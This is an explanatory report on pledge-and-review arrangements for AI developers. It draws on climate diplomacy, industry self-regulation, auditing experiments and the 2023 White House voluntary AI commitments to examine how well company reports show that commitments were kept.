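# Pledge and review for AI developers: voluntary commitments and the evidence of compliance

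## How pledge and review works, and what its reports can show

Pledge and review is an arrangement in which participants set or accept flexible commitments, report what they have done to meet them, and undergo periodic assessment, with little or no formal enforcement. Diplomats devised it for climate change. Since 2023 governments have used much the same arrangement with frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, starting with the voluntary commitments the White House obtained from seven companies that July. For example, a company promises to let outsiders test a model before release. It later publishes an account of the testing, and someone outside the company compares the account with the promise. The company isn't fined if the two don't match, so much depends on how reliable the account and the comparison are as evidence.

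### A proposal from the climate talks

The term "pledge and review" goes back to June 1991, when the committee drafting the UN climate convention met in Geneva for its second session. Western European governments wanted numerical limits on emissions with deadlines, and the United States did not. At the first session, according to Weinger's *Thirty years on* (2023), delegates from industrial states had already asked for a flexible system that would let countries adopt their own strategies. Japan now proposed a compromise. According to a passage quoted on a climate-history blog (All Our Yesterdays' *June 23, 1991* (2025)), states would sign a convention with no commitments in it, pledge whatever targets they could, and review the pledges and their implementation at an agreed interval. The secretariat's catalogue entry, UNFCCC's *Set of informal papers provided by delegations* (1991), instead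 describes the Japanese paper as a possible mechanism for implementing commitments defined on the basis of the convention. The two descriptions differ on where the commitments come from, and people have since used the term for both versions. AI companies, too, sometimes write their own commitments and sometimes sign a government's text.

Environmental groups called pledge and review "hedge and retreat", but part of it survived in the 1992 climate convention. Bodansky (2011), in *A Tale of Two Architectures*, identifies Article 4.1 as a version of it. That article legally requires all parties to develop national climate policies and report on them, but leaves the content to each state. Article 4.2 gave developed countries a common, non-binding aim of returning to their 1990 emissions by 2000. Bodansky concludes that who writes a commitment is a separate matter from whether it is legally binding.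 This distinction also applies to AI companies, since a law can oblige a firm to follow a policy whose contents the firm chose. Climate negotiators rejected pledge and review in 2009 but, as Milkoreit recounts in *The Paris Agreement on Climate Change*, then built the 2015 Paris Agreement on it.

### The cycle, step by step

The wording of a pledge determines how far anyone can later check whether it was kept. For example, a developer might make this pledge about testing its models for help with biological weapons: "We will commission outside tests before every release." If it then released a model without those tests, the breach would be visible and have a specific date. "We will seek to involve outside experts" is an effort pledge, which commits the developer only to try, and a single phone call to an expert might be enough to keep it.

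The next step is a report, usually a self-report in which the company describes what it has done and chooses what to include. It may appear in a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards.

The next step is review. *Under What Conditions Does International Review Alter National Policy?* (Hale, 2016) finds that reviews in international bodies follow a fairly standard routine, in which a state or an independent group reports on the state's behaviour, often against some standard, and other governments, experts or civil society groups question it. Some reviews end in a formal verdict, but many do not. For the developer in the example, the reviewer's access matters most. A reviewer who has only public documents can compare the company's account with its promise. One who can read the test logs and talk to the testers can attempt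 verification, which means checking the claim against evidence that the company does not fully control.

The company may explain a gap, fix it or ignore it, and customers, employees and legislators decide whether they care. Finally, the company revises its pledge. Ideally, each round is more demanding than the last, but nothing in the basic arrangement stops a company from promising less.

### Why not simply enforce rules?

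Under enforced rules, an authority sets the obligation, inspectors gather their own evidence, and violators face a penalty. *Paris* (Keohane and Oppenheimer 2016) gives trade as the standard case: a country that violates World Trade Organization rules can lose benefits of membership. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, could also be enforced. Substitutes for the chemicals turned out to be cheap, compliance was easy to monitor, and only a few countries were likely to stay out or cheat, so the threat of trade sanctions against them was credible. None of these conditions held for climate change.

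Where commitments can't be enforced, pledge and review at least draws more participants. According to Bodansky, the negotiated targets of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol covered about a quarter of global carbon dioxide emissions. By the end of the Paris conference, 187 countries had submitted pledges. However, the pledges are likely to be smaller. *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory* (Lippert and Tremewan, 2021) summarises theoretical work by the economist Bård Harstad in which parties who set their own contributions typically pledge less than they would under top-down bargaining, and more of them join for that reason. Parties can also agree on pledges quickly because they don't have to settle how much each of them owes.

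Bodansky defends the approach because it gives countries time to learn from experience and to trust the system. This seems the best argument for using it with AI. In 2023, a regulator who wanted to mandate an adequate test for dangerous capabilities had no settled standard to copy. Wang, Huang and colleagues grant in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) that voluntary measures let companies pilot different approaches. Hale describes a related argument, from the "managerial" school of thought associated with Abram and Antonia Chayes, that states seldom cheat on purpose. More often, the agreement was ambiguous, the state lacked the means to comply, or something unforeseen happened. If so, a reviewer who helps to solve the problem will do more good than one who punishes.

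The main objection to pledge and review is the same looseness that makes it possible. Keohane and Oppenheimer warn that without transparency one should expect "unobserved reneging" and misleading official statements. Robert Falkner, writing about the same agreement, notes that governments tend to voice lofty aspirations and avoid tough decisions. Wang and colleagues write that a company can likewise sign and do nothing, do only part of what it promised, or act in ways that no outsider can check. A public promise can also create the illusion of significant action when nothing has changed, in which case the pledge is arguably worse than none. When the White House commitments appeared, Ee and O'Brien wrote in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that it was unclear how forceful the commitments would be without legislation.

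Compliance rates are also hard to interpret because states choose which agreements to sign. States generally comply with international agreements, but Hale points to the old suspicion that they mostly sign ones that require little of them. A high compliance rate is therefore weak evidence that an agreement achieved anything.

### Does review change behaviour?

Economists have tested the effect of review in the laboratory. In theory, a grade that carries no reward or penalty is "cheap talk" (Barrett 2015, slides) and should have no effect. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested this on 195 students at Magdeburg in groups of five. Each player held 5 chips worth €0.10 each and 15 worth €1 each, and every chip contributed to the common pool returned €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed 50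 or fewer of its 100 chips, every member lost €20. Above 50, the chance of that loss fell steadily, reaching zero at 100. The players chose a group target, announced non-binding pledges, and then contributed in two rounds. Some groups had no review, while in others the players graded one another after the pledges, between the two rounds or at the end.

Review raised players' pledges more reliably than their contributions. Grading after the pledges or between the rounds made no statistically significant difference to contributions. In the groups that graded at the end, contributions were 19% higher and the average chance of the loss was 62% rather than 84%, but with about ten groups in each condition, the difference was only borderline significant (P = 0.112). Low pledges predicted contributions better than high ones, because players who pledged little nearly always gave little, while those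 who pledged a lot only sometimes gave a lot. Players also graded themselves more favorably than their peers did, which is some reason to be cautious about self-reports in general.

Lippert and Tremewan got a more encouraging result with a different kind of review. Two players made pledges, saw each other's, and voted on whether to go ahead. If either voted no, the pledges lapsed and both players received a fallback payment. This raised efficiency in every version of the game, and the gain lasted through all twenty repetitions when the fallback was a fixed sum. Lippert and Tremewan's explanation is that a willing cooperator could test a partner's intentions without risk. Reviewers of AI companies ordinarily have no such veto, and their position looks more like that of the students handing out grades. *Can the Paris Agreement deliver ambitious climate cooperation?* (Cherry, Kallbekken and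 colleagues, 2021) reports a third experiment, in which pledge and review failed to improve cooperation, though it could act as a safeguard. Students playing for a few euros are a poor stand-in for a company with investors and a reputation, but the burden of proof should probably still lie with anyone who claims that publicity alone is enough to make pledges effective.

### What a favourable review may establish

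If the developer in the example publishes its report and a reviewer approves it, the approval may mean only that the document exists, which is easy to check and score. Wang and colleagues, for example, used only information that the companies had released, and gave a point when that information was enough to show that a company had met part of a commitment.

To confirm that the company did what the document describes, the reviewer needs more evidence, such as the contract with the outside testers, the dated results, and a conversation with the testers about which version of the model they had and for how long.

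The public presumably wants to know whether risk or harm fell as a result, and a company can keep its pledge perfectly without showing that. The tests might have been too weak to find anything, or they might have found something alarming and the company might have released the model anyway. Hale similarly distinguishes compliance, which is behaviour that meets an agreement, from cooperation, which is behaviour that produces joint gains. A country can comply with a treaty that requires almost nothing of it, while many countries fall short of the World Health Organization's demanding health regulations but improve their health systems in the attempt. To show that a pledge reduced harm, a reviewer has to estimate what would have happened without it, and Barrett and Dannenberg point out that nobody will ever observe the emissions of a world without the Paris Agreement. This is even harder for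 rare catastrophes, because a year without one is likely whether or not the safeguards work.

### When a report is evidence

A favourable report supports the claim that a firm complies only to the extent that compliant firms are likelier to publish one than non-compliant firms. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, makes this exact. Let C stand for "the firm complies" and R for "the firm publishes a favourable report":

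P(C | R) = P(R | C) × P(C) / [P(R | C) × P(C) + P(R | not C) × P(not C)]

A hypothetical example shows how much a favourable report should raise an observer's confidence that a firm complies with its commitments. Out of 100 firms, 60 comply, so an observer who knows nothing else about a firm should be 60% confident that it complies. If 90% of the compliant firms and 60% of the non-compliant firms publish favourable reports, there will be 54 reports from compliant firms and 24 from non-compliant ones. An observer who sees one of these 78 reports should therefore be 54/78, or about 69%, confident that the firm complies, a gain of only nine percentage points.

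Suppose someone checks the reports before publication, and only 20% of the non-compliant firms can then publish a favourable one. That leaves 8 misleading reports beside the 54 accurate ones, so confidence that a firm with a favourable report is compliant rises to 54/62, or about 87%. The compliant firms' reports are now stronger evidence because other firms find them harder to imitate, even though the compliant firms have changed nothing.

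How much a report should change a reader's confidence depends on the ratio of the two publication rates, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio. It is 1.5 without checking (90/60) and 4.5 with it (90/20). If both kinds of firm published at the same rate, the ratio would be 1, and a report of any length should leave the reader's confidence unchanged. A second unchecked report would raise confidence from 69% to 77% if it were independent of the first, but a firm willing to publish one misleading report will probably publish another, so the second report should raise confidence by less than that.

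The meaning of C also matters. An observer who is 87% confident that the company ran its tests may be far less confident that the tests made anyone safer.

In the same example, 22 of the 100 firms publish nothing when reports are not checked, and 6 of those comply, so silence should lower confidence that a firm complies from 60% to 27%. With checking, silence should lower it to 16%. But checking may also put off compliant firms if it is expensive or exposes trade secrets. If only 45% of compliant firms would submit to it, a favourable report still raises confidence to 77%, but silence lowers it only to 51% and is therefore weak evidence.

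### When silence reveals bad news

Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News*, argued in 1981 that buyers should take a seller's silence as a sign of poor quality. In a simple version of the argument, sellers have goods whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each seller knows its own goods' quality and can prove it at no cost, and buyers pay what they expect the goods to be worth. If every seller kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, 50, so every seller above 50 would do better to prove its quality. Buyers would then expect the remaining silent sellers to average 25, so those above 25 would disclose too. This would continue until only the very worst sellers had nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked for AI developers, nobody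 would need to compel disclosure, because the public could treat each missing test result as a bad one.

The argument depends on assumptions that rarely hold in full. The most important is that sellers can stay silent but cannot lie. If they could lie without penalty, a seller with quality 10 would claim 90, and buyers would learn nothing from the claims. The argument also assumes that disclosure costs nothing. If it costs the equivalent of 10 points of quality, unravelling stops at 20, and every seller below that stays silent.

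The audience must also know what is missing. Suppose that half the sellers never tested their goods and that buyers cannot tell which half. A seller with a poor result can then hide among those with no result, and on the same scale every tested seller below about 41 gains by doing so. Readers of a system card are usually in a similar position, because they don't know which tests the developer ran. The audience also has to draw the inference from a missing result and act on it, as the buyers do by paying less. Readers who have never heard of a particular test can't do this, because they won't notice that its result is missing.

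Companies may also have good reasons for silence. Wang and colleagues accept that security concerns may lead a developer to say little about how it protects its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. They also note that most of the White House commitments did not include a promise to publish anything, so a company may have kept its word without leaving public evidence. A zero in their scoring means that they did not find sufficient public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. They recommend that companies disclose how they meet each commitment, in a form that others can verify. A fixed list of required results with a publication date would partly achieve this, because readers could see which results were missing.

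## What earlier pledge-and-review programmes achieved

### The Paris Agreement

The 2015 Paris Agreement specifies which documents states must file and when, which voluntary AI commitments mostly do not. Every five years, each state must prepare a climate pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and file it in a public registry. It must also take domestic measures aimed at meeting the pledge, but it has no legal duty to meet it. A state fails to comply if it files nothing, but it can comply fully even if it pledges to cut its emissions by 40% and cuts them by only 10%.

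States also submit a biennial transparency report on their emissions and progress. Technical experts review the report, and other governments then question the state about it. Under rules the parties adopted in 2018, the experts check whether the report follows the guidelines but may not judge whether the pledge is adequate. Every five years, a "global stocktake" compares the states' collective progress with the treaty's goals, without grading individual states. A compliance committee follows up on missing pledges and reports. The UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) describes the committee as "non-adversarial and non-punitive".

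Most states missed the 10 February 2025 deadline for their latest pledges under the Paris Agreement. Only 24 of the 195 parties had filed by early April, 18 of them on time, according to UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025). By July 2026 the total had risen to 149 of 194 parties (UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026)). By 9 November it was 163, according to a draft text from that month's climate summit (UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026)). States did better with the transparency reports, which are mandatory for all but the least developed countries and small island states. Three months after the deadline at the end of 2024, 37 states had at least one required document missing. By July 2026, only 14 of 119 did.

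The committee opened 208 cases in 2025 over missing pledges and reports. Opening a case means sending the government a reminder and offering a consultation. Most of the missing documents eventually arrived, though not only because of the committee, since governments also had to prepare for a climate summit in November 2025. Twelve states never answered. In July 2026 the committee's members disagreed about whether to name them and postponed the decision. The committee may also take up "significant and persistent inconsistencies" in a state's reports, but only with that state's consent, and it was still working out what would count as such an inconsistency.

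The reviewers have fallen behind as well. By July 2026 they had conducted 84 expert reviews, and 49 states had taken their turn answering other governments' questions. Another 37 were due to do so in November, which would leave 108 still to be questioned when the second round of reports fell due on 31 December.

The pledges are far too small to meet the treaty's goals. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) summarises the latest annual estimate by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), from 21 October 2026. If states fully implement their current pledges, global emissions in 2035 will be 11–15% below their 2025 level. The most ambitious path that UNEP still considers feasible, in which warming exceeds 1.5°C and returns to it by 2100, requires a 45% cut. UNEP's executive summary, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts the gap between the pledges and this path at 16 billion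 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year in 2035, assuming that states also keep pledges conditional on, for example, foreign finance. Total emissions in 2025 were 58.4 billion tonnes. The gap to a path that stays below 2°C is 6 billion tonnes.

UNEP measured the emissions gap against a less demanding path in this edition, because the 1.5°C path in its 2025 report had assumed cuts starting in 2020 that never happened. Against the old path, the gap would have been 25 billion tonnes. A reader who compared only the headline figures from one year to the next could therefore mistake the change of path for progress.

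A separate UN estimate, reported in Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026), is that the pledges of 154 countries would cut emissions by 6% by 2035. Limiting warming to 1.5°C would take a cut of about 60% from 2019 levels by then. The previous year's estimate was 10%, but it included the United States, which has since left the agreement, and used modelled figures for the many pledges not yet submitted.

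The UN's climate chief, Stiell (2026), in *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery*, credits UN-convened cooperation with lowering expected warming from well over 4°C to about 2.6°C, provided that states implement all their current pledges. UNEP finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but also that solar and wind power have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts since 2015. Some of that growth would surely have happened without the agreement. In a summary of the UNEP report, the climate scientist Rogelj (2026) points out that the countries on track to meet their pledges typically set targets that allow much higher emissions than current trends would produce anyway.

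An AI company could also promise only what it already planned to do, and outsiders would find this harder to notice than in a country's climate pledge. Analysts can estimate a country's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel it burns, add up every country's pledge, and compare the total with a path that limits warming to 1.5°C. They can't do this with AI companies' safety commitments, because there is no agreed unit for measuring the danger from a model and nobody knows how much total effort would be enough.

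### Why review raised promises more than contributions

In Barrett and Dannenberg's laboratory game, groups of five students pledged and then contributed chips to avert a shared loss. On average, they pledged less than their group's target and contributed less than they had pledged. The Paris figures follow the same pattern. The goal is to limit warming to 1.5°C, but the pledges lead to about 2.6°C, and UNEP expects current policies to lead to 2.8°C.

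In the game, each player proposed a target for the group, and the median proposal became the target. The instructions never mentioned climate change or cooperation, and players saw one another's numbers after each stage. The average proposal was 79 chips out of a possible 100 in groups without grading, and about 92 in groups whose members knew they would grade one another after the pledges or at the end.

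Higher targets went with higher pledges, and higher pledges led players to expect more of one another. These expectations mattered most to contributions. Players gave about 0.77 chips more for each extra chip they expected the others to give on average, but only 0.31 more for each extra chip they had pledged. After accounting for targets, pledges and expectations, Barrett and Dannenberg detected no separate effect of grading on contributions. So if review works, it seems to do so by persuading people that others will do their share.

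The grades depended on what the graders could see. Before anyone had contributed, players who pledged more got better grades. Halfway through, the graders ignored pledges and judged players by what they had given. At the end, they marked down players who had pledged a lot, since many of them had not delivered. This is a reason to distrust any review of an AI company that takes place before the company has had to give anything up, because the reviewer has only the promise to grade.

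A few players could also spoil the result for their whole group. Of the 39 groups, 11 contributed at least 75 chips, enough for a better than even chance of avoiding the loss. Only one of these 11 contained a free rider, defined as a player who gave five chips or fewer in the first round. The six groups that made the loss certain had 1.66 free riders on average, and the other players responded by cutting their contributions in the second round. There are few frontier developers, so one defector might have a similar effect on the rest. However, the students knew exactly what everyone else had given, while AI companies don't know this about their rivals' safety work and may hold back merely because they suspect others are doing so.

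### Responsible Care

Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, which left few outsiders to compare with the members. That comparison is easier for Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, because many American firms stayed out of it. The programme began in Canada in 1985, and the US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted it in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow guiding principles and six codes of management practice, on subjects such as pollution prevention, process safety and emergency planning. They assessed their own progress and reported it to the association. The association could expel a company that neglected the codes, but it had not done so by the time researchers examined the programme.

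King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical firms between 1987 and 1996. They used the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which larger plants must by law report their releases of listed chemicals. Because some chemicals do far more harm per kilogram and big plants release more, they weighted the releases by toxicity and estimated how much a plant of a given size and line of business would normally release each year. They scored each plant by how far it was above or below that estimate, combined the scores of each firm's plants, and tested whether members improved faster than non-members.

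Researchers found no evidence that the programme's members improved faster than non-members, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. The firms that joined also tended to pollute more than comparable firms before joining. Members' emissions fell over the period, which their association could present as a success, but emissions were falling across the industry. Only the comparison with non-members showed that the programme had no measurable benefit.

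King and Lenox attribute the result to the lack of sanctions. The public finds it hard to tell one chemical company from another, so a disaster at one plant damages the reputation of the whole industry. This gives firms a common interest in higher standards, but it also lets a firm with poor practices join, benefit from the better reputation other members have earned, and save the cost of improving. Peer pressure and shared norms, which supporters of self-regulation had hoped would prevent this, don't seem to have been enough in this case.

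One objection is that the firms under most public pressure may have been the most likely to join, and their plants may have been the hardest to clean up. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this statistically, and their estimate was worse for the programme: plants owned by members released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants owned by non-members. Yet in a companion study, they found that membership reduced the likelihood of an industrial accident by more than two thirds. Perhaps the codes worked where companies already had a reason to follow them, since an explosion destroys the owner's property and makes the news, while slightly higher routine emissions do neither. If so, AI companies would be more likely to keep pledges on protecting their model weights from theft than pledges on risks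 that fall mostly on other people.

In the 2000s the association, by then renamed the American Chemistry Council, began to require outside certification. An auditor now visits each member and checks its management system, meaning its procedures for setting goals, assigning responsibility and correcting failures. This is better than self-assessment, but a company can have all the right procedures and still pollute more than its neighbours.

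King and Lenox's study would be difficult to repeat for AI. Their method needed many firms outside the programme and a measure of harm that the law required both members and non-members to report. Most leading American AI developers signed the same commitments in 2023, and no inventory of AI harms covers signatories and non-signatories comparably.

### Who pays the auditor: Gujarat

Outside certification is only as reliable as the certifier, who usually works for the company being certified. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured how much this matters in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential must submit an annual environmental audit to the state regulator. Ordinarily, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation could expect to lose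 the client.

Working with the regulator, the economists randomly divided 473 plants into two groups for 2009 and 2010. One group kept the old system. In the other, the economists changed four things at once:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not shop around.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audits and measured the same pollutants again.
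- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the re-checks earned more.

Under the old system, the auditors' readings clustered suspiciously just below the legal limits. The auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust) in chimney gases, but the re-checks showed that 59% did.

Although accredited outsiders signed these audits, a clean report was very weak evidence that a plant complied. If every plant the auditors flagged really was in violation, then out of 100 plants, 41 complied and received clean reports, and another 52 violated the limit but also received clean reports. A clean report therefore raised the chance that a plant complied from 41% to only 41/93, or about 44%.

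Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report a violating reading as compliant. If the same reduction applied to these 100 plants, there would be about 10 false clean reports and 41 true ones, so a clean report would raise the probability that a plant was compliant to about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year and reported more truthfully where the new rules applied, so the difference didn't come from hiring more honest people.

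Plants in the reformed group cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters. This is the best evidence from any of these programmes that more truthful reporting can change behaviour, because the plants were assigned to the new rules at random. It's less clear which of the changes caused the reduction, since the main comparison tests all of them together.

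The regulator could also order a plant to close or have its water and electricity cut off, and it concentrated its heaviest penalties on extreme violators, which were also the plants that cleaned up most. A truthful report about an AI company that had only made a voluntary promise would carry no such threat. The re-checks also depended on a standard instrument that gives a second visitor roughly the same reading as the first. AI auditors have no equivalent, and two teams that test a model for dangerous capabilities may get different answers because one was better at drawing the capability out. With only a handful of developers and few qualified auditors, random assignment can't do as much as it did among hundreds of plants, although paying auditors from a common pool would still remove the incentive to please the client.

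### The Global Network Initiative

The Global Network Initiative (GNI) is closer to AI in one way, because its assessors go inside technology companies that guard their secrets. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo founded it in 2008 with human rights groups, academics and investors. Critics had attacked all three companies over censorship or surveillance in China, where Yahoo had handed over user data that helped convict a journalist. Members promise to protect users' privacy and freedom of expression when governments demand that they remove content or disclose data.

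Every few years, each company chooses and pays a GNI-accredited assessor to examine it. The assessor interviews employees, reads internal policies, and studies selected cases in which the company received a government demand. The assessor therefore learns much more than an outsider could from public documents. But the company may withhold material to protect trade secrets, legal privilege or users' privacy, or because a law forbids disclosure. The full report goes to GNI's board, on which the member companies sit alongside the other groups, and the public gets a summary.

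The board then decides whether the company is making "good-faith efforts to implement the GNI Principles with improvement over time". This standard suits an effort pledge, but it is difficult to fail. A company that gives in to an improper demand can pass if it has a sensible procedure and is improving it. The board reached a favourable verdict on three companies in the first round of assessments, five in the second, and all eleven in the third, which covered 2018 and 2019. Perhaps every member deserved it, since a company with no intention of trying has little reason to join. But a verdict that every company receives doesn't help readers tell them apart. The assessments may be more useful to the companies, because assessors also recommend changes and the next assessor can ask about them.

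The limits on access mattered in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much data the agency was obtaining from American internet companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group and a GNI member since the start, resigned that October, mainly because the law prevented the companies from telling their GNI partners about the surveillance. The foundation no longer felt able to put its name to joint statements about the companies. GNI published its first verdicts three months later. All three founding companies passed, but GNI acknowledged that the assessors had been unable to look at secret national security demands in the United States. The verdicts therefore did not cover how the companies had handled those demands, which is what most readers would have wanted to know.

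A second member, New York University's Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, left in 2016, objecting that GNI had not developed concrete enough benchmarks or a rigorous way to measure companies against them.

The comparison with GNI probably makes AI safety commitments look more reliable than they are. An internet company often has commercial reasons to resist a government that wants its users' data, so the GNI principles mostly require what it partly wants to do anyway. An AI safety commitment may require a company to delay its own product while a rival releases one, which gives the company more to gain from choosing a lenient assessor and interpreting "good faith" generously.

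### A model with penalties

None of the voluntary programmes punished participants for failing to deliver on their pledges. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) uses game theory to study a different arrangement, in which AI firms can choose whether to make a safety commitment but are penalised if they break it.

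Two firms race to complete W steps of development and win a prize B, which they share if they finish together. In every round, a firm works either safely or unsafely. Safe work has a small cost and proceeds at speed 1, while unsafe work has no such cost and proceeds at a higher speed, s. If an unsafe firm wins, there is a probability p that a disaster wipes out its gains. The firms also earn a little income along the way, but the prize is so large that the income and the cost of safety hardly affect the results. Leaving them out, the average payoffs per round are:

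| | Each firm's payoff | With B = 10,000, W = 100, s = 1.5 and p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | B/2W | 50 each |
| One unsafe, one safe | (1 − p)sB/W for the unsafe firm, 0 for the safe one | 60 and 0 |
| Both unsafe | (1 − p)sB/2W | 30 each |

With these numbers, a firm does better by working unsafely whatever its rival does. It gets 60 instead of 50 against a safe rival, and 30 instead of 0 against an unsafe one. So both firms work unsafely and get 30 each, although they could have had 50 each by working safely.

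This conflict exists only for a middle range of risks. Two safe firms do better than two unsafe ones when p exceeds 1 − 1/s, which is one third in the example. But a firm equally likely to meet a safe or an unsafe rival chooses safety only when p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or about 78%. Above 78%, firms choose safety without any help. Below one third, both firms gain by taking the risk, and Han and colleagues treat safety rules there as over-regulation.

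Han and colleagues then let the two firms make a commitment before the race. It takes effect only if both agree. If one firm breaks it, the other can slow the violator down by giving up some of its own speed, or an outside institution can slow the violator down instead. A firm that openly declines to commit faces no penalty. They simulate a population of 100 firms that tend to copy whichever strategies earn the most, and calculate how common each strategy becomes.

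When the risk is low, most firms decline to commit and work unsafely. In the lower part of the middle range, the most common strategy is to commit, keep the commitment and punish partners who don't. At higher risks, most firms work safely without committing. Han and colleagues compare this with a system that punishes all unsafe work, even by firms that made no commitment. When punishment is effective and does little harm to the firm imposing it, that system makes firms too cautious in low-risk races. When punishment does a lot of harm to the firm imposing it, the system leaves too much unsafe work in the middle range. The commitment option does better in both cases, and the results are similar when an institution does the punishing.

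Han and colleagues' model mainly compares two ways of using penalties. They don't separately compare commitments with and without penalties, but under the model's payoffs, a firm that signed a commitment without penalties and then worked unsafely would get 60, while a partner that kept the commitment would get nothing. Signing would therefore give neither firm a reason to be safe. In the simulations, firms that commit and cheat can survive when punishment is inefficient.

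The model's assumptions favour commitments. Each firm can see whether its partner worked safely in the previous round and can slow down a partner that cheated, but AI companies have no obvious way to slow down a competitor. If there is a disaster, only the reckless firm loses its winnings. "Social welfare" in the model covers only the racing firms. If a disaster also harmed the public, safety would be better for society in some of the races where Han and colleagues recommend leaving unsafe firms alone. They suggest damage to a violator's public reputation as one possible punishment. That could work between real companies, but somebody would first have to find out about the violation.

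## The 2023 White House commitments and the study that scored them

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight commitments. The terms are in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, a document of about three pages. The companies promised to:

1. test their models by red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, with both their own staff and outside experts;
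2. "work toward" sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. invest in cybersecurity and safeguards against insiders, to protect unreleased model weights;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws, either through a new bounty or prize or by adding AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme;
5. develop watermarks or other ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images;
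6. publish a report on every significant new model, covering its capabilities, limitations and safety tests;
7. prioritise research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. Under the sixth, a model report should include the results of adversarial testing, so readers can see a breach if the results are missing. Under the seventh, companies commit "generally" to things like protecting children, which almost any company could claim to be doing. The red-teaming commitment falls between these two. It lists subjects that deserve "significant attention", including whether a model can copy itself, but doesn't specify how much testing is enough. None of the eight commitments requires a company to hold back a model that does badly in its tests.

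A scope clause narrows the promises further. Where a commitment mentions particular models, it applies only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4, Claude 2 and a few others as examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, the clause covers most of the leading models of 2024, but if it means the frontier at any given time, a company that always stayed slightly behind the leader would never have to test or report on anything under these commitments.

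Eight more companies joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023): Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The text they signed, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, covers any model more powerful than the signatory's own previous best, so it applies even to companies behind the leader, though it still exempts their less powerful models. The new text also has more qualifiers. For example, companies need to test for the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

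Neither text appoints a reviewer or asks companies to report on how they are keeping the commitments, so journalists and academics ended up doing the reviewing. The sixth commitment calls for reports only on models, and a company could publish all of them without mentioning its bounties or its defences against insiders. The administration called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding rules, which may be why it set up no process for checking compliance.

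### From eight commitments to 30 indicators

Wang and colleagues did the most thorough review, adapting the method of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which regularly scores how much AI developers disclose. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the White House text. For example, the sentence about protecting children also mentions trust and safety teams, safety research and privacy, so it became four indicators. The number of indicators per commitment ranges from two for bounties to seven for public reporting. Because every indicator counts equally, public reporting makes up almost a quarter of a company's score and the protection of model weights only a tenth. This weighting reflects how many separate things the White House listed under each commitment and has little to do with how much each commitment matters for safety.

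A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it met the indicator. Wang and colleagues accepted blog posts, technical reports, model cards and policies, and used only what they had gathered by 31 December 2024. They excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis because they thought it fairer to let companies control their scores through what they published. They searched by hand and also asked Perplexity, an AI search service, a standard question about each company and indicator. For indicators about a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as o1 for OpenAI or Llama 3.3 for Meta.

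The study scored 16 companies on 30 indicators of whether they had shown that they kept their commitments, for a total of 480 scores. Two of the four researchers independently assigned every score from the same evidence, citing a source and a quotation for each, and they agreed on 363 (75.6%). All four then settled the rest by discussion. Wang and colleagues call the initial agreement substantial, but two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. They attribute the disagreements mainly to the commitments' ambiguous wording and the uneven detail in companies' documents.

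Wang and colleagues had to write their own criteria to score the vaguer promises, and they publish these with a reason for each score. Some criteria are stricter than the promises. The fourth commitment lets a company either set up a new bounty programme or add AI to an existing one, but the researchers made each option a separate indicator. Adobe, Amazon, Google and Meta added AI to an existing programme, which was all they had promised, and got one point out of two. The 16 companies averaged 34% on this commitment, although half of them met at least one of the two indicators.

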